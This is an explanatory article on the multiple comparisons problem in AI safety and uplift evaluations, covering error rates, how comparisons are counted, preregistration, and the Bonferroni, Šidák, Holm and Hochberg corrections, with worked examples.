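# Multiple comparisons in AI safety evaluations: chance findings across many tasks and how to correct for them

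## Why testing many tasks produces chance findings

The multiple comparisons problem arises when researchers run many statistical tests in one study. Each test has a small chance of showing a difference where none exists, so every added test raises the chance of at least one false finding.

Safety evaluations of AI models often have this problem because they usually involve many comparisons. Before a release, a developer compares the new model with its predecessor on many categories of harmful requests. Other evaluations measure uplift, which is the improvement in people's performance on a task when they have an AI model as well as ordinary resources. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, and score both on several tasks. Both kinds of evaluation compare two conditions many times, and readers then look for the results that stand out.

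In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its previous production model across its categories of disallowed content. It reported no statistically significant differences except in a few categories, including gore. Earlier, it had described GPT-5.4 Thinking as generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with significant improvements on two evaluations, one about self-harm and one about non-violent illicit activity. How strongly these results suggest that the models really changed in those areas depends partly on how many comparisons OpenAI made.

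### One task

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people) for eight weeks. On one of the five tasks, 53 people in the model group succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 in the internet-only group (55.3%).

The null hypothesis is the assumption that a comparison has no real effect behind it. Here it means that the 95 people who succeeded would have succeeded in either group, and that the split of 53 to 42 reflects only where the random assignment happened to put them. Imagine dealing the same 153 people into the two groups over and over. On average the model group would receive about 48 of the 95 successes. How often would it receive 53 or more? About 5.9% of the time, and that is the p-value: the probability, if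 the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (Statisticians call this dealing-out procedure Fisher's exact test. The version here is one-sided, since Hong and colleagues asked only whether models helped.)

By convention, a result counts as significant when its p-value is below a threshold, alpha, of 0.05, so 0.059 is just too high. If one more of the 95 successes had occurred in the model group instead of the other group, the p-value would have been about 0.03 and the result on that task would have been significant.

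The p-value of 0.059 is calculated by assuming that the models made no difference, so it does not mean there is a 5.9% chance that this assumption is true. A small p-value also does not identify the cause of a difference. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a low score in the hate category to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Such requests do not violate its policies, so the drop would not have shown a loss of safety even if it were statistically significant.

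Two errors are possible on any one task. A false positive, or Type I error, is a statistically significant result when no real effect exists. A false negative, or Type II error, is a failure to detect a real effect. If the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 0.05 threshold produces a false positive 5% of the time. The rate is often lower when the data are counts of people, because counts are whole numbers. It is nearer 3% in the example, but the arithmetic below uses the full 5%.

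Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power on their primary outcome (the result a study names in advance as its main test), which was completion of three of the tasks. They expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to succeed. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6% of people without models and 5.2% of people with them succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, or a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Corrections for multiple comparisons that require smaller p-values reduce power further.

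### Twenty tasks

Now suppose that a study has twenty tasks, and that the model makes no difference to any of them. Suppose also that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Each test has a probability of 1 − alpha, or 0.95, of correctly showing nothing. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that m tests all show nothing is (1 − alpha)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

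1 − (1 − alpha)^m

In a twenty-task study with no real effects, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^20, or 35.8%, so the chance of at least one is 64.2%. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or 37.7%. This multiplies the number of tests that could produce the false positive by the chance that a given test does and the chance that the other nineteen do not. The chance of two or more is the remaining 26.4%. Exactly one false positive is therefore the most likely outcome, slightly more likely than none.

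The expected number of false positives, meaning the average over many such studies, is m × alpha. At an alpha of 0.05, that is one for twenty tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a paper on automated changes to the instructions that models receive, uses the same calculation to get three for sixty tests.

| Independent tests, no real effects | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of two or more | Expected number |
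|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.3% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 8.6% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 26.4% | 1 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 72.1% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 5 |

If a safety report compares two models on fifteen independent categories and nothing has changed in any of them, there is a 17% chance that two or more will still show a significant difference. Two significant differences out of fifteen are therefore only weak evidence that something changed, much weaker than the label "statistically significant" on each one suggests.

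An evaluation can involve many more than twenty comparisons. Comparing every model with every other produces k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k models, so four models give six comparisons and ten give forty-five. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a paper on AI evaluations with small samples, simulates up to twenty groups, which makes 190 pairs. If all twenty groups were equal, we would expect between nine and ten false positives at the usual threshold.

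Confidence intervals have the same problem as p-values. A 95% interval contains the true difference in 95% of studies, but that rate applies to each interval separately. The chance that twenty independent intervals all contain their true values is again 35.8%.

### When the same people or questions lie behind every task

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but evaluators usually give every task to the same people or put the same questions to every model, so chance differences carry over from one test to the next. If random assignment happens to put the more capable people in the model group, that group will tend to do better on all twenty tasks, whether or not the model helps with any of them.

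Dependence of this kind doesn't change the expected number of false positives. Averages add up regardless of how the tests are related, so twenty tests at 5% still give one false positive on average. But the false positives are concentrated in fewer studies, so more studies have none and the rest tend to have several at once.

If twenty tests are perfectly correlated, they always agree and amount to a single test. The chance of any false positive drops to 5%, but in that 5% of studies all twenty tests give false positives. Real evaluations fall between independence and perfect correlation. The middle row of the next table assumes twenty one-sided tests whose statistics are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair.

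| Correlation between the twenty tests | At least one false positive | Five or more | Average number in studies that have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64.2% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 6.5% | 2.9 |
| 1 (always agree) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20 |

Correlation between tests makes a study less likely to have any false positives, but the ones that do occur tend to come in groups, which makes them look more convincing. Five significant results out of twenty would be very unlikely by chance if the tests were independent, but at a correlation of 0.5 this happens in about one study in fifteen. A reader who expects one false positive by chance, and concludes that five must mean something, is assuming that the tests are independent, which they probably are not.

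Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four models of equal ability answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs without any correction. At least one false positive appeared in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions, compared with the 26.5% expected from independent tests. These tests are not independent because each model takes part in three of the six comparisons, so a lucky run by one model pushes three results in the same direction.

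Six tests at the 5% level produce an average of 0.3 false positives per study, whether or not the tests are correlated, but positive correlation clusters them in fewer studies. If the tests are independent, 26.5% of studies have at least one false positive, and those studies average 1.1 each. In the correlated case, only 19.2% of studies have any, and they average almost 1.6. Mandujano Reyes concludes that the independence formula is a poor check on a simulation. It is also a poor estimate of the risk in a real evaluation, although it errs on the high side when the tests are positively correlated, as they usually are.

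Hong and colleagues ran nineteen tests in their trial, close to the twenty in the example. They tested five completion outcomes, repeated those tests on the 128 people who had attended enough sessions, compared how long people took on five outcomes, and checked whether four participant characteristics changed the effect of having a model. Two of the nineteen tests gave p-values below 0.05. Among the people who had attended enough sessions, the model group succeeded more often on one task (p = 0.025), and the model group as a whole finished a task about six days sooner (p = 0.02).

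Both results concern the same task, the one with the p-value of 0.059 above. They also come from largely the same people, and anyone who succeeds early has by definition succeeded. The results are therefore closer to two further looks at one difference between the groups than to two findings that confirm each other. Hong and colleagues conclude that access to models improved performance on this task, and they may well be right. But we would expect about one false positive in nineteen tests by chance, and because these two results are dependent, a false positive in one would often come with a false positive in the other.

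In the same trial, Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the model group ahead on 21 of them. This result also needs caution, because the steps are far from independent. A person who never starts a task fails every later step of it too, so a few slow starters in one group can lower that group's results across a whole sequence. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a lead at least this large would occur about once in 180,000 tries. When Hong and colleagues analysed the furthest step each person reached on each task, the estimated probability that models had helped ranged from 81% to 96%, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the coin-toss figure implies.

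### Three error rates

When a study includes many tests, its error rate can be defined in more than one sensible way, and statisticians have named three of them.

The per-comparison error rate is the chance of a false positive on a single test. At the usual threshold, it is 5% however many tests the evaluator runs. Without a correction, the evaluator controls only this rate.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family, which is a set of comparisons whose error rate is controlled together. The 64.2% for twenty independent tests is a family-wise error rate. A family with ten false positives counts the same as a family with one.

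The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, with the share counted as zero when no results are called significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* describes it as less conservative than the family-wise error rate and suited to exploratory work with many measurements.

These error rates can differ widely for the same study. Suppose the model has a real effect on five of the twenty independent tasks, and each test has 80% power to detect it. On average, the study finds four of the five real effects and adds 0.75 false positives from the other fifteen tasks. The per-comparison error rate is 5%, the family-wise error rate is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%, and the false discovery rate is about 14%. More than half of such studies therefore contain at least one false positive, even though most of the significant results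 are real.

That reassurance depends on there being real effects to find. If the model has an effect on only one of the twenty tasks, the study should produce 0.8 true findings and 0.95 false ones on average, so a significant result is more likely to be due to chance than to a real effect. If the model has no effect on any task, every finding is false, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate of 64.2%. The threshold is 0.05 in all three cases, and the evaluator cannot tell from a single p-value which case applies.

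The same uncertainty arises with real data. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly. If the models were equally good, an average of 0.75 pairs would have differed significantly by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all five. Only three of the five remained significant after a correction that limits the family-wise error rate. The other two might be false positives or true differences too small to pass the stricter threshold, and we can't determine which from these data.

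The choice of error rate depends on how significant results will be used. The family-wise error rate is the relevant one if a single false alarm on any task would delay a release. The false discovery rate is more useful if an evaluator is screening a hundred tasks to choose ten for closer study, because a couple of false positives among the ten would do little harm. Each rate has its own correction procedures.

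Multiple comparisons became a subject of its own in the 1950s, when statisticians such as John Tukey and Henry Scheffé worked on experiments with a modest number of groups. Tukey developed the family-wise error rate in 1953. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995. It became widely used in genetics, where researchers were soon measuring tens of thousands of genes at once, and guarding against even one false positive would have hidden most of the real effects. According to Mandujano Reyes, Janez Demšar showed in 2006 that uncorrected pairwise tests could produce unstable rankings of machine learning classifiers, programs that sort data into categories.

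## Deciding which comparisons to count together

Every calculation so far has taken the number of comparisons as known. In a real evaluation, that number can be hard to determine because it depends on more than the number of tasks and because not every comparison belongs in the same count.

### How ten tasks become 540 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps people with ten tasks. Graders give every answer two marks out of ten, one for accuracy and one for completeness. The developer wants results for students, for professionals, and for everyone together. Analysts compare the average marks, how many people reached a mark of 5, and how many reached 8, since a model could produce more excellent answers without changing the average much. Some participants use the model with its ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), some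 use it with a longer one, and some have only the internet. These three conditions make three pairs by the k(k − 1)/2 formula.

| Choice | Options | Comparisons so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 10 |
| Measures: accuracy, completeness | 2 | 20 |
| Participants: students, professionals, everyone | 3 | 60 |
| Scoring: average mark, share reaching 5, share reaching 8 | 3 | 180 |
| Pairs of conditions | 3 | 540 |

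If the model made no difference with either prompt, 540 tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce 27 false positives on average. The same answers supply the average mark and both pass rates, so the tests overlap heavily and the actual number of false positives would vary widely between studies.

These choices are all ordinary. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run randomised trials of AI uplift or similar studies. Some of them recommended using several performance measures and scoring sub-tasks separately to measure complex tasks better. This is good advice about measurement, but it also increases the number of comparisons and leaves less data for each. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Dividing 110 people among the three conditions and two kinds of participant in the example would leave about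 18 in each group.

The number of comparisons grows even faster when models are compared with each other. Mandujano Reyes compared six models in 15 pairs, on questions from 14 subjects. Testing every pair separately in every subject would have taken 210 tests. But the right count depends on what the evaluator is trying to decide. Someone who only wants to know whether five new models differ from one existing model needs five comparisons, or 70 across the 14 subjects.

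### One decision, one family

A common rule is that a family consists of the tests that support one decision, so nobody has to correct for all 540 comparisons at once. In *Adjusting for Multiple Comparisons* (2020), the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences makes a correction only if one policy decision rests on more than one hypothesis or outcome and the analysis plan declares those hypotheses confirmatory, meaning that the study sets out to test them. The office makes no correction for hypotheses that the plan declares exploratory, meaning that the study uses them only to look for ideas.

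Its sample wording is for a trial of postcards that remind people to get vaccinated. It gives the ordinary p-value in the text and the stricter threshold the result had to meet, 0.017 instead of 0.05, in a footnote. Readers can therefore see both the evidence for that result and the correction for the other comparisons.

In the invented study, suppose the developer will decide whether to add safeguards by comparing average accuracy, across all participants, between the ordinary prompt and the internet alone. The family then has ten tests, one per task. The developer can use the other 530 comparisons to choose what to study next, but not to support the decision. If the developer later adds safeguards because professionals gave more complete answers, that comparison was also part of the decision, and the family should have included more than ten tests.

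One study can also contain two families. Suppose six of the tasks bear on safeguards against biological misuse and four on safeguards against hacking. If the developer decides about each set of safeguards separately, each family gets its own 5% error rate. The chance of a false positive somewhere in the study is then nearly 10% (1 − 0.95², if the families are independent), which is reasonable if the decisions really are separate.

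Geneticists do something similar. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, describe studies that test about a million genetic variants for a link with some trait. Researchers divide 0.05 by a million to get a threshold of 0.00000005, but they don't adjust it for the number of traits they study. Pawitan and Sjölander call this inconsistent, though it makes some sense under the rule about decisions, because someone looking for the genes behind one disease will act on the results for that disease.

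The rule also stops evaluators from weakening the correction by splitting their results across two reports, which they could do if a family were all the tests in one report. If five of the ten tasks move to a second report, all ten still inform the same decision about safeguards, so the family still has ten tests.

### Three claims from the same ten tests

Whether the ten tests need a correction also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

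If the claim is that the model is dangerous on at least one of the ten tests, any of them could produce that claim by chance. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the risk is about 40% if the tests are independent. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies testing medicines, gives the example of a burn treatment that would succeed if it either sped up healing or reduced scarring. The guidance puts the risk for ten independent outcomes at 22%, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour. When there is no real difference, a two-sided test at 0.05 gives a false result in each direction 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who runs two-sided tests but acts only on increases in danger could use the 22% figure, which is still far above 5%.

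After applying a standard correction for the family-wise error rate, an evaluator can name each task that passes the corrected test as showing danger, with at most a 5% chance that the list includes any false positives. *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) points out that these corrections work even when some effects are real and others are not. Some critics had thought that a correction could support only the vague conclusion that something differs somewhere.

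A claim about one task that the evaluator named beforehand needs no correction. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients can function. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten comparisons gives 0.07, which isn't significant. But if the researchers had declared in advance that the index was their main interest, they could have used 0.007 without correction. They could have chosen the index for any reason, as long as they chose it before seeing the data.

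A decision can also require every test to succeed. The FDA's example is a migraine drug that must relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Adding tests doesn't raise the risk of a false success, because all of them must succeed, but it does lower power. With two independent tests at 80% power each, the chance that both detect a real effect is 64%.

### Whether to correct at all

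Some researchers think routine correction is a mistake. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that corrections reduce false positives only by increasing false negatives. He also objected to the assumption behind them that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. In his view, nature follows regular laws, and scientists who are too afraid of false leads will miss important findings.

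Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, argued that a patient's abnormally low red blood cell reading does not become normal because the doctor also ordered a platelet count. By the same reasoning, evidence that a model helps with one task shouldn't weaken because the evaluator also tested nine others. Perneger also asked where the counting would stop, and whether it should include unpublished tests, tests in later papers on the same data, or every test a researcher has run in a lifetime.

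Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that the family-wise error rate grows with the number of tests, but each test keeps its own 5% error rate, even among millions. Rubin's example is a survey that compares men's and women's attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics. A claim that they differ on at least one subject needs a correction, because a false positive in any of the three tests could produce it. In Rubin's view, a claim about biology alone needs no correction, even if the researcher also makes separate claims about chemistry and physics.

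This means a researcher could sometimes claim a difference in biology but not a difference in at least one of the three subjects, although the first claim implies the second. Suppose the p-value for biology were 0.03 and the other two were large. The result for biology would meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but not the threshold of about 0.017 required by a correction for three tests. I think asking how the researcher came to make a claim about biology resolves this oddity.

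The p-value of 0.03 supports both claims if the researcher named biology in advance, but neither if the researcher picked biology because it had the smallest p-value.

The main reply to Rothman, Perneger and Rubin concerns selection. When an evaluator runs twenty tests and reports the best result, the claim is no longer about a particular task, because different data would have singled out a different one. The 5% error rate applies to a task chosen beforehand. If the twenty tests are independent and there are no real effects, the smallest p-value has a 50% chance of falling below 0.034 and a 64.2% chance of falling below 0.05.

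Perneger's own examples fit this reply. A doctor who orders one blood test because of a patient's symptoms has chosen the question in advance. Perneger accepts that a correction makes sense when a healthy person has a set of tests at a general check-up, or when researchers search for associations without a hypothesis. Testing a new model on twenty tasks to see whether anything turns up is much more like the check-up.

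Frane answers the other objections. Two true null hypotheses are enough to nearly double the family-wise error rate, so a correction doesn't require anyone to believe that chance explains everything. Frane describes the choice of a family as "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like the choice of a sample size, and argues that the proper remedy for false negatives is a larger sample. Larger samples are hard to get in uplift studies, where suitable participants are scarce and expensive, so Rothman's worry about missed effects still applies there.

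Perneger also concedes that corrections are right for repeated decisions, such as a factory's decisions about whether to ship each batch of light bulbs. If the factory tested twenty samples from each batch and rejected the batch when any one sample did badly, it would throw away too many good batches. A developer who applies a fixed rule to every new model, adding safeguards if any task shows uplift, is in much the same position, so even by Perneger's reasoning that rule needs a correction. For a study that only presents evidence, he recommends that researchers describe every test they ran and why, without adjusting the p-values.

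Two people can still reach different conclusions from the same data. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine that a second research group working only on the Karnofsky index asks for that part of the cancer data. The second group can call the result significant, while the group that tested all ten characteristics cannot. But if the first group had offered the data because the index stood out, the second group would also need to correct for all ten tests. In practice nobody records which group approached the other, and readers can't tell from the p-value alone.

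### Comparisons that nobody reports

An evaluator can run a single test and still have a multiple comparisons problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, trace this to choices that researchers make after seeing their data. They imagine a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a maths test differ when its questions are about health care rather than the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one reasonable test and doesn't feel they have searched for a result, but different data would have led them to run a different test.

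Suppose an evaluator has results for students and for professionals, sees which group gained more from the model, and runs a one-sided test on only that group. If the model has no effect on either group, the chance of a false positive is 9.8%, the same as if the evaluator had tested both and reported the better one. With five groups to choose from, the chance is 22.6%.

Gelman and Loken describe two psychology studies, published in the same journal in the same year, that looked for effects of the menstrual cycle, one on the colour of women's clothes and the other on their voting intentions. One team compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results. Gelman and Loken don't accuse either team of trying many versions of the analysis. They argue that a p-value can mislead even if researchers try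 only one, because it is valid only if they would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Uplift studies involve many similar choices. Paskov and colleagues report that people in the internet-only group sometimes use AI anyway, and that some researchers monitor for this and remove those participants. The researchers must decide how much AI use justifies removal. Developers may also update a model partway through a study without announcing it, and the researchers must then decide whether to keep the earlier results. Each option may be defensible, but an analyst who already knows which one makes the difference significant can't choose neutrally. Correcting for multiple comparisons helps little here, because nobody knows how many tests to correct for.

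Reruns also raise the chance of a false positive. If an evaluator repeats a test on fresh data until it gives a significant result, and reports only that run, that chance is 22.6% within five attempts and more than half within fourteen. The temptation to rerun is greatest with automated tests. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that a human study needs new participants each time, while evaluators can simply rerun a benchmark.

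Adding data to an existing sample raises the risk more slowly, because the old results remain in the total. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a scientist who tests 100 people and plans to add another 100 if the first result isn't significant. Using the ordinary threshold at both stages would give an overall false positive rate of about 8%. Keeping it at 5% requires a p-value below about 0.029 at each stage. So a p-value of 0.036 from the first 100 people would not be significant, even though the second stage never took place. A scientist with identical data and no plan to continue could call it significant. This follows from the definition of an error rate, which covers everything the scientist would have done, though Pawitan and Sjölander find it disturbing.

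Unreported comparisons can also be spread across organisations. If 100 teams each test one effect that doesn't exist, about five will get significant results, and those five are the most likely to publish. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews. Readers of the published studies can't include the missing ones when they count comparisons.

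### Fixing the comparisons in advance

Preregistration means writing down the whole plan for collecting and analysing the data before the study begins, ideally in a public registry. The data then can't influence the choice of test, which removes the forking paths. The FDA wants drug companies to specify all outcomes, time points, patient groups and analyses beforehand, and not to change the analysis plan once they know who received the drug. A plan for an uplift study would also need rules for participants who break the protocol, model updates and reruns.

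Preregistration lets readers count the comparisons, but it doesn't reduce their number. Frane criticises the common belief that planned tests need no correction. A developer who preregistered all 540 comparisons in the invented study could still expect 27 false positives if the model had no effect.

Planning every analysis in advance can also be impractical. Gelman and Loken write that their most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that they could hardly have preregistered most of their projects. Where new data are easy to get, they suggest exploring first and then checking the findings in a new, preregistered study. They cite the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment and repeated the experiment before publishing it. The repeat had more than 99% power, judging by the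 first result, but its p-value was 0.59. This kind of check can be easy with an automated evaluation, because the evaluator can explore half of the questions and save the other half for the confirmation.

The simplest way to reduce the number of comparisons is to name one primary outcome, which can pool several tasks. A single test needs no correction. Under the FDA's approach, secondary outcomes get a formal test only if the primary outcome succeeds, and the overall error rate has to be controlled across both. Exploratory outcomes need no correction because they aren't used to draw conclusions. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the model group did no better on the primary outcome, so by this standard the two results with p-values below 0.05 are leads for further study.

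An evaluator who needs answers on several tasks can instead test them in a fixed order. Each test uses the full 0.05 threshold, but the evaluator stops at the first result that isn't significant.

This procedure needs no correction, because the evaluator can't get a false positive anywhere without getting one on the first task in the list where the model has no real effect. Any significant results above that task are true findings. Results below it count only if that task also comes out significant, which would itself be a false positive. The chance of that is at most 5%, for any number of tasks and any correlation between them.

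The drawback of fixed-order testing is that it stops at the first non-significant result. In the FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001, but the second does not count as significant under this method. Making an exception for it would bring back the original problem of chance findings. Long lists are risky even when every effect is real. With 80% power on each of four independent tests, the chance that all four are significant is only 41%. Fixed-order testing therefore suits an evaluator who has good reason to expect effects on some tasks more than on others, and is poorly suited to searching for dangers without knowing where they are likely to be.

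Splitting alpha avoids the dependence on order. The evaluator divides the 0.05 among the tasks in advance, and the chance of any false positive can't exceed the total. The shares needn't be equal. The FDA gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four outcomes, which produce thresholds of 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. A larger share gives a task more power, so it makes sense to give more to tasks where missing an effect would be most serious. The next table applies the methods to four invented p-values, with the tasks in their planned order.

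| Task | p-value | Fixed order (0.05 each) | Equal split (0.0125 each) | Unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.018 | Significant | Not significant | Significant (below 0.02) |
| B | 0.030 | Significant | Not significant | Not significant (above 0.015) |
| C | 0.004 | Significant | Significant | Significant (below 0.01) |
| D | 0.200 | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant (above 0.005) |

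Fixed-order testing finds the most effects here, but only because task D came last. If the evaluator had put D first, testing would have stopped immediately, with no significant results, while either split would still have found the effect on task C. All three methods keep the family-wise error rate within 5%, as long as the evaluator chooses the method, order and weights before seeing any p-values.

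## Limiting the chance of even one false positive

Fixed-order testing and unequal splits of alpha both require the evaluator to have a reason, before seeing the data, to favour some tasks over others. An evaluator searching for unknown dangers rarely has one. Several procedures treat all tasks alike and keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. They differ in their assumptions about the tests and in how many real effects they detect.

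Suppose an uplift study has twenty tasks, and eight of them have p-values below 0.05: 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.011, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.048. Without a correction, the evaluator would report uplift on all eight. Chance alone would produce one such result on average, so some of the eight are probably real unless the tasks are strongly correlated. The evaluator still has to decide which of them to report.

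### Dividing the threshold equally

The Bonferroni correction splits alpha equally among the tests. With m tests and an alpha of 0.05, the evaluator calls a result significant only if its p-value is no larger than 0.05/m. For twenty tests the threshold is 0.0025, so only the results with p-values of 0.0004 and 0.0021 are significant. The third result, at 0.0026, is just above the threshold.

The proof consists of adding probabilities. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If m₀ of the m tasks have no real effect, each of those has at most an alpha/m chance of a false positive, so:

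chance of at least one false positive ≤ m₀ × alpha/m ≤ alpha

The bound holds even if the tests aren't independent. If false positives tend to occur together, the sum counts a study with several of them several times, so the true error rate is below the bound. The bound also holds no matter which tasks have real effects, which statisticians call strong control. *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) contrasts this with weak control, which covers only the case where no task has an effect. Weak control would be little use in a safety evaluation, because a real danger on one task could leave the other nineteen unprotected against false alarms.

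With twenty independent tests, the Bonferroni correction gives a family-wise error rate of 4.9%, just under the 5% target. If the twenty tests always agree, the rate is only 0.25%, and the evaluator has given up a lot of statistical power unnecessarily. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, the correction reduced the family-wise error rate from 19.2% to 4.2%, which is between these two cases.

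An evaluator can also keep the threshold at 0.05 and multiply each p-value by m, up to a maximum of 1. For the third task, this adjusted p-value is 20 × 0.0026, or 0.052. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the smallest of the nineteen p-values was 0.02, which would become 0.38. This correction is somewhat strict for such closely related tests, but a milder one would have to multiply the p-value by less than 2.5, instead of 19, to bring it below 0.05.

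Zbyněk Šidák published a slightly looser threshold in 1967. It comes from the formula for independent tests, 1 − (1 − alpha)^m, solved for the per-test threshold that makes the family-wise error rate exactly 5%:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/m)

For twenty tests this is 0.00256, so the result at 0.0026 is still not significant. Šidák's threshold is never more than 2.6% above Bonferroni's. The formula assumes independent tests, but Šidák proved that it also keeps the family-wise error rate within 5% for two-sided tests on normally distributed statistics with any correlation. Even if neither condition holds, the tests' false positive probabilities add up to at most 5.13%, and the family-wise error rate can't exceed that sum, so an evaluator risks little by using the formula.

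### Relaxing the threshold after each success

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to get more out of the Bonferroni correction without any new assumptions:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with alpha/m. If it is larger than that, stop, and call nothing significant.
3. Otherwise call it significant, and compare the next with alpha/(m − 1), the one after with alpha/(m − 2), and so on.
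4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the remaining ones are not significant.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.00250 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0.00263 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 0.00278 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.00294 | 0.120 | 0.102 |
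| 5 | 0.011 | 0.0025 | 0.00313 | 0.220 | 0.176 |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.0025 | 0.00333 | 0.420 | 0.315 |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.0025 | 0.00357 | 0.680 | 0.476 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.0025 | 0.00385 | 0.960 | 0.624 |

Holm's procedure finds three significant results where Bonferroni's finds two. It stops at the fourth, because 0.006 is above 0.00294.

To see why the later thresholds can be looser, suppose that fifteen of the twenty tasks have no real effect. Before its first false positive, the procedure can have called only the five real effects significant, so at least fifteen tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/15. A false positive is therefore possible only if at least one of the fifteen tasks without an effect has a p-value of 0.05/15 or less. The chance of that is at most fifteen times 0.05/15, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of tasks without effects and any dependence between them.

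Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, so Holm argued that his procedure should replace Bonferroni wherever people use it for testing. How much it helps depends on the other results. Holm gives an example with ten independent tests: four have no effect, four have very large effects, and two have moderate ones. The Bonferroni correction detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Holm's procedure. The four large effects pass early, which loosens the thresholds for the remaining tests. If almost nothing in a study has a real effect, the two procedures nearly always agree.

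Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggested that public health researchers had neglected Holm's procedure because Holm described it as a series of decisions and not as a change to p-values. Expressed as a change to p-values, the procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, again with a maximum of 1. It then raises any product that is lower than the one before it to match. Without this last step, a result could be significant even though the procedure had already stopped.

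The choice between Bonferroni and Holm can change the result of a real comparison. In the second of Mandujano Reyes's two analyses of the six small open models on MMLU-Pro, one pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 for fifteen pairs. Two other pairs had already passed, so Holm's threshold for the third would have been 0.05/13, or 0.0038, and the pair would have counted as different. A result this close to the threshold deserves little confidence under either procedure.

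Hochberg's procedure uses the same thresholds as Holm's but starts from the other end. The evaluator compares the largest p-value with 0.05, the second largest with 0.05/2, and so on, stopping at the first one that meets its threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. On the invented list, this gives the same three results. The two procedures would differ if the fourth and fifth smallest p-values were 0.0030 and 0.0031. With Holm's, the evaluator would still stop at the fourth, which is above its threshold of 0.00294. With Hochberg's, the evaluator would reach the fifth first, and because it is below its threshold of 0.00313, all five results would be significant.

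Hochberg's procedure gets its extra power by assuming that a test by R. J. Simes keeps its error rate. Simes proved that it does for independent p-values and found by simulation that it also did for several kinds of correlated data. The error rate can be too high when p-values are negatively correlated. With two tests, the worst case is a false positive rate of 7.5%. This happens if exactly one p-value falls below 0.025 in 5% of studies and both fall between 0.025 and 0.05 in another 2.5%. Scores from the same people on different tasks usually have positive correlations, so this problem is unlikely in an uplift study. Holm's procedure doesn't need the assumption and rarely finds fewer significant results.

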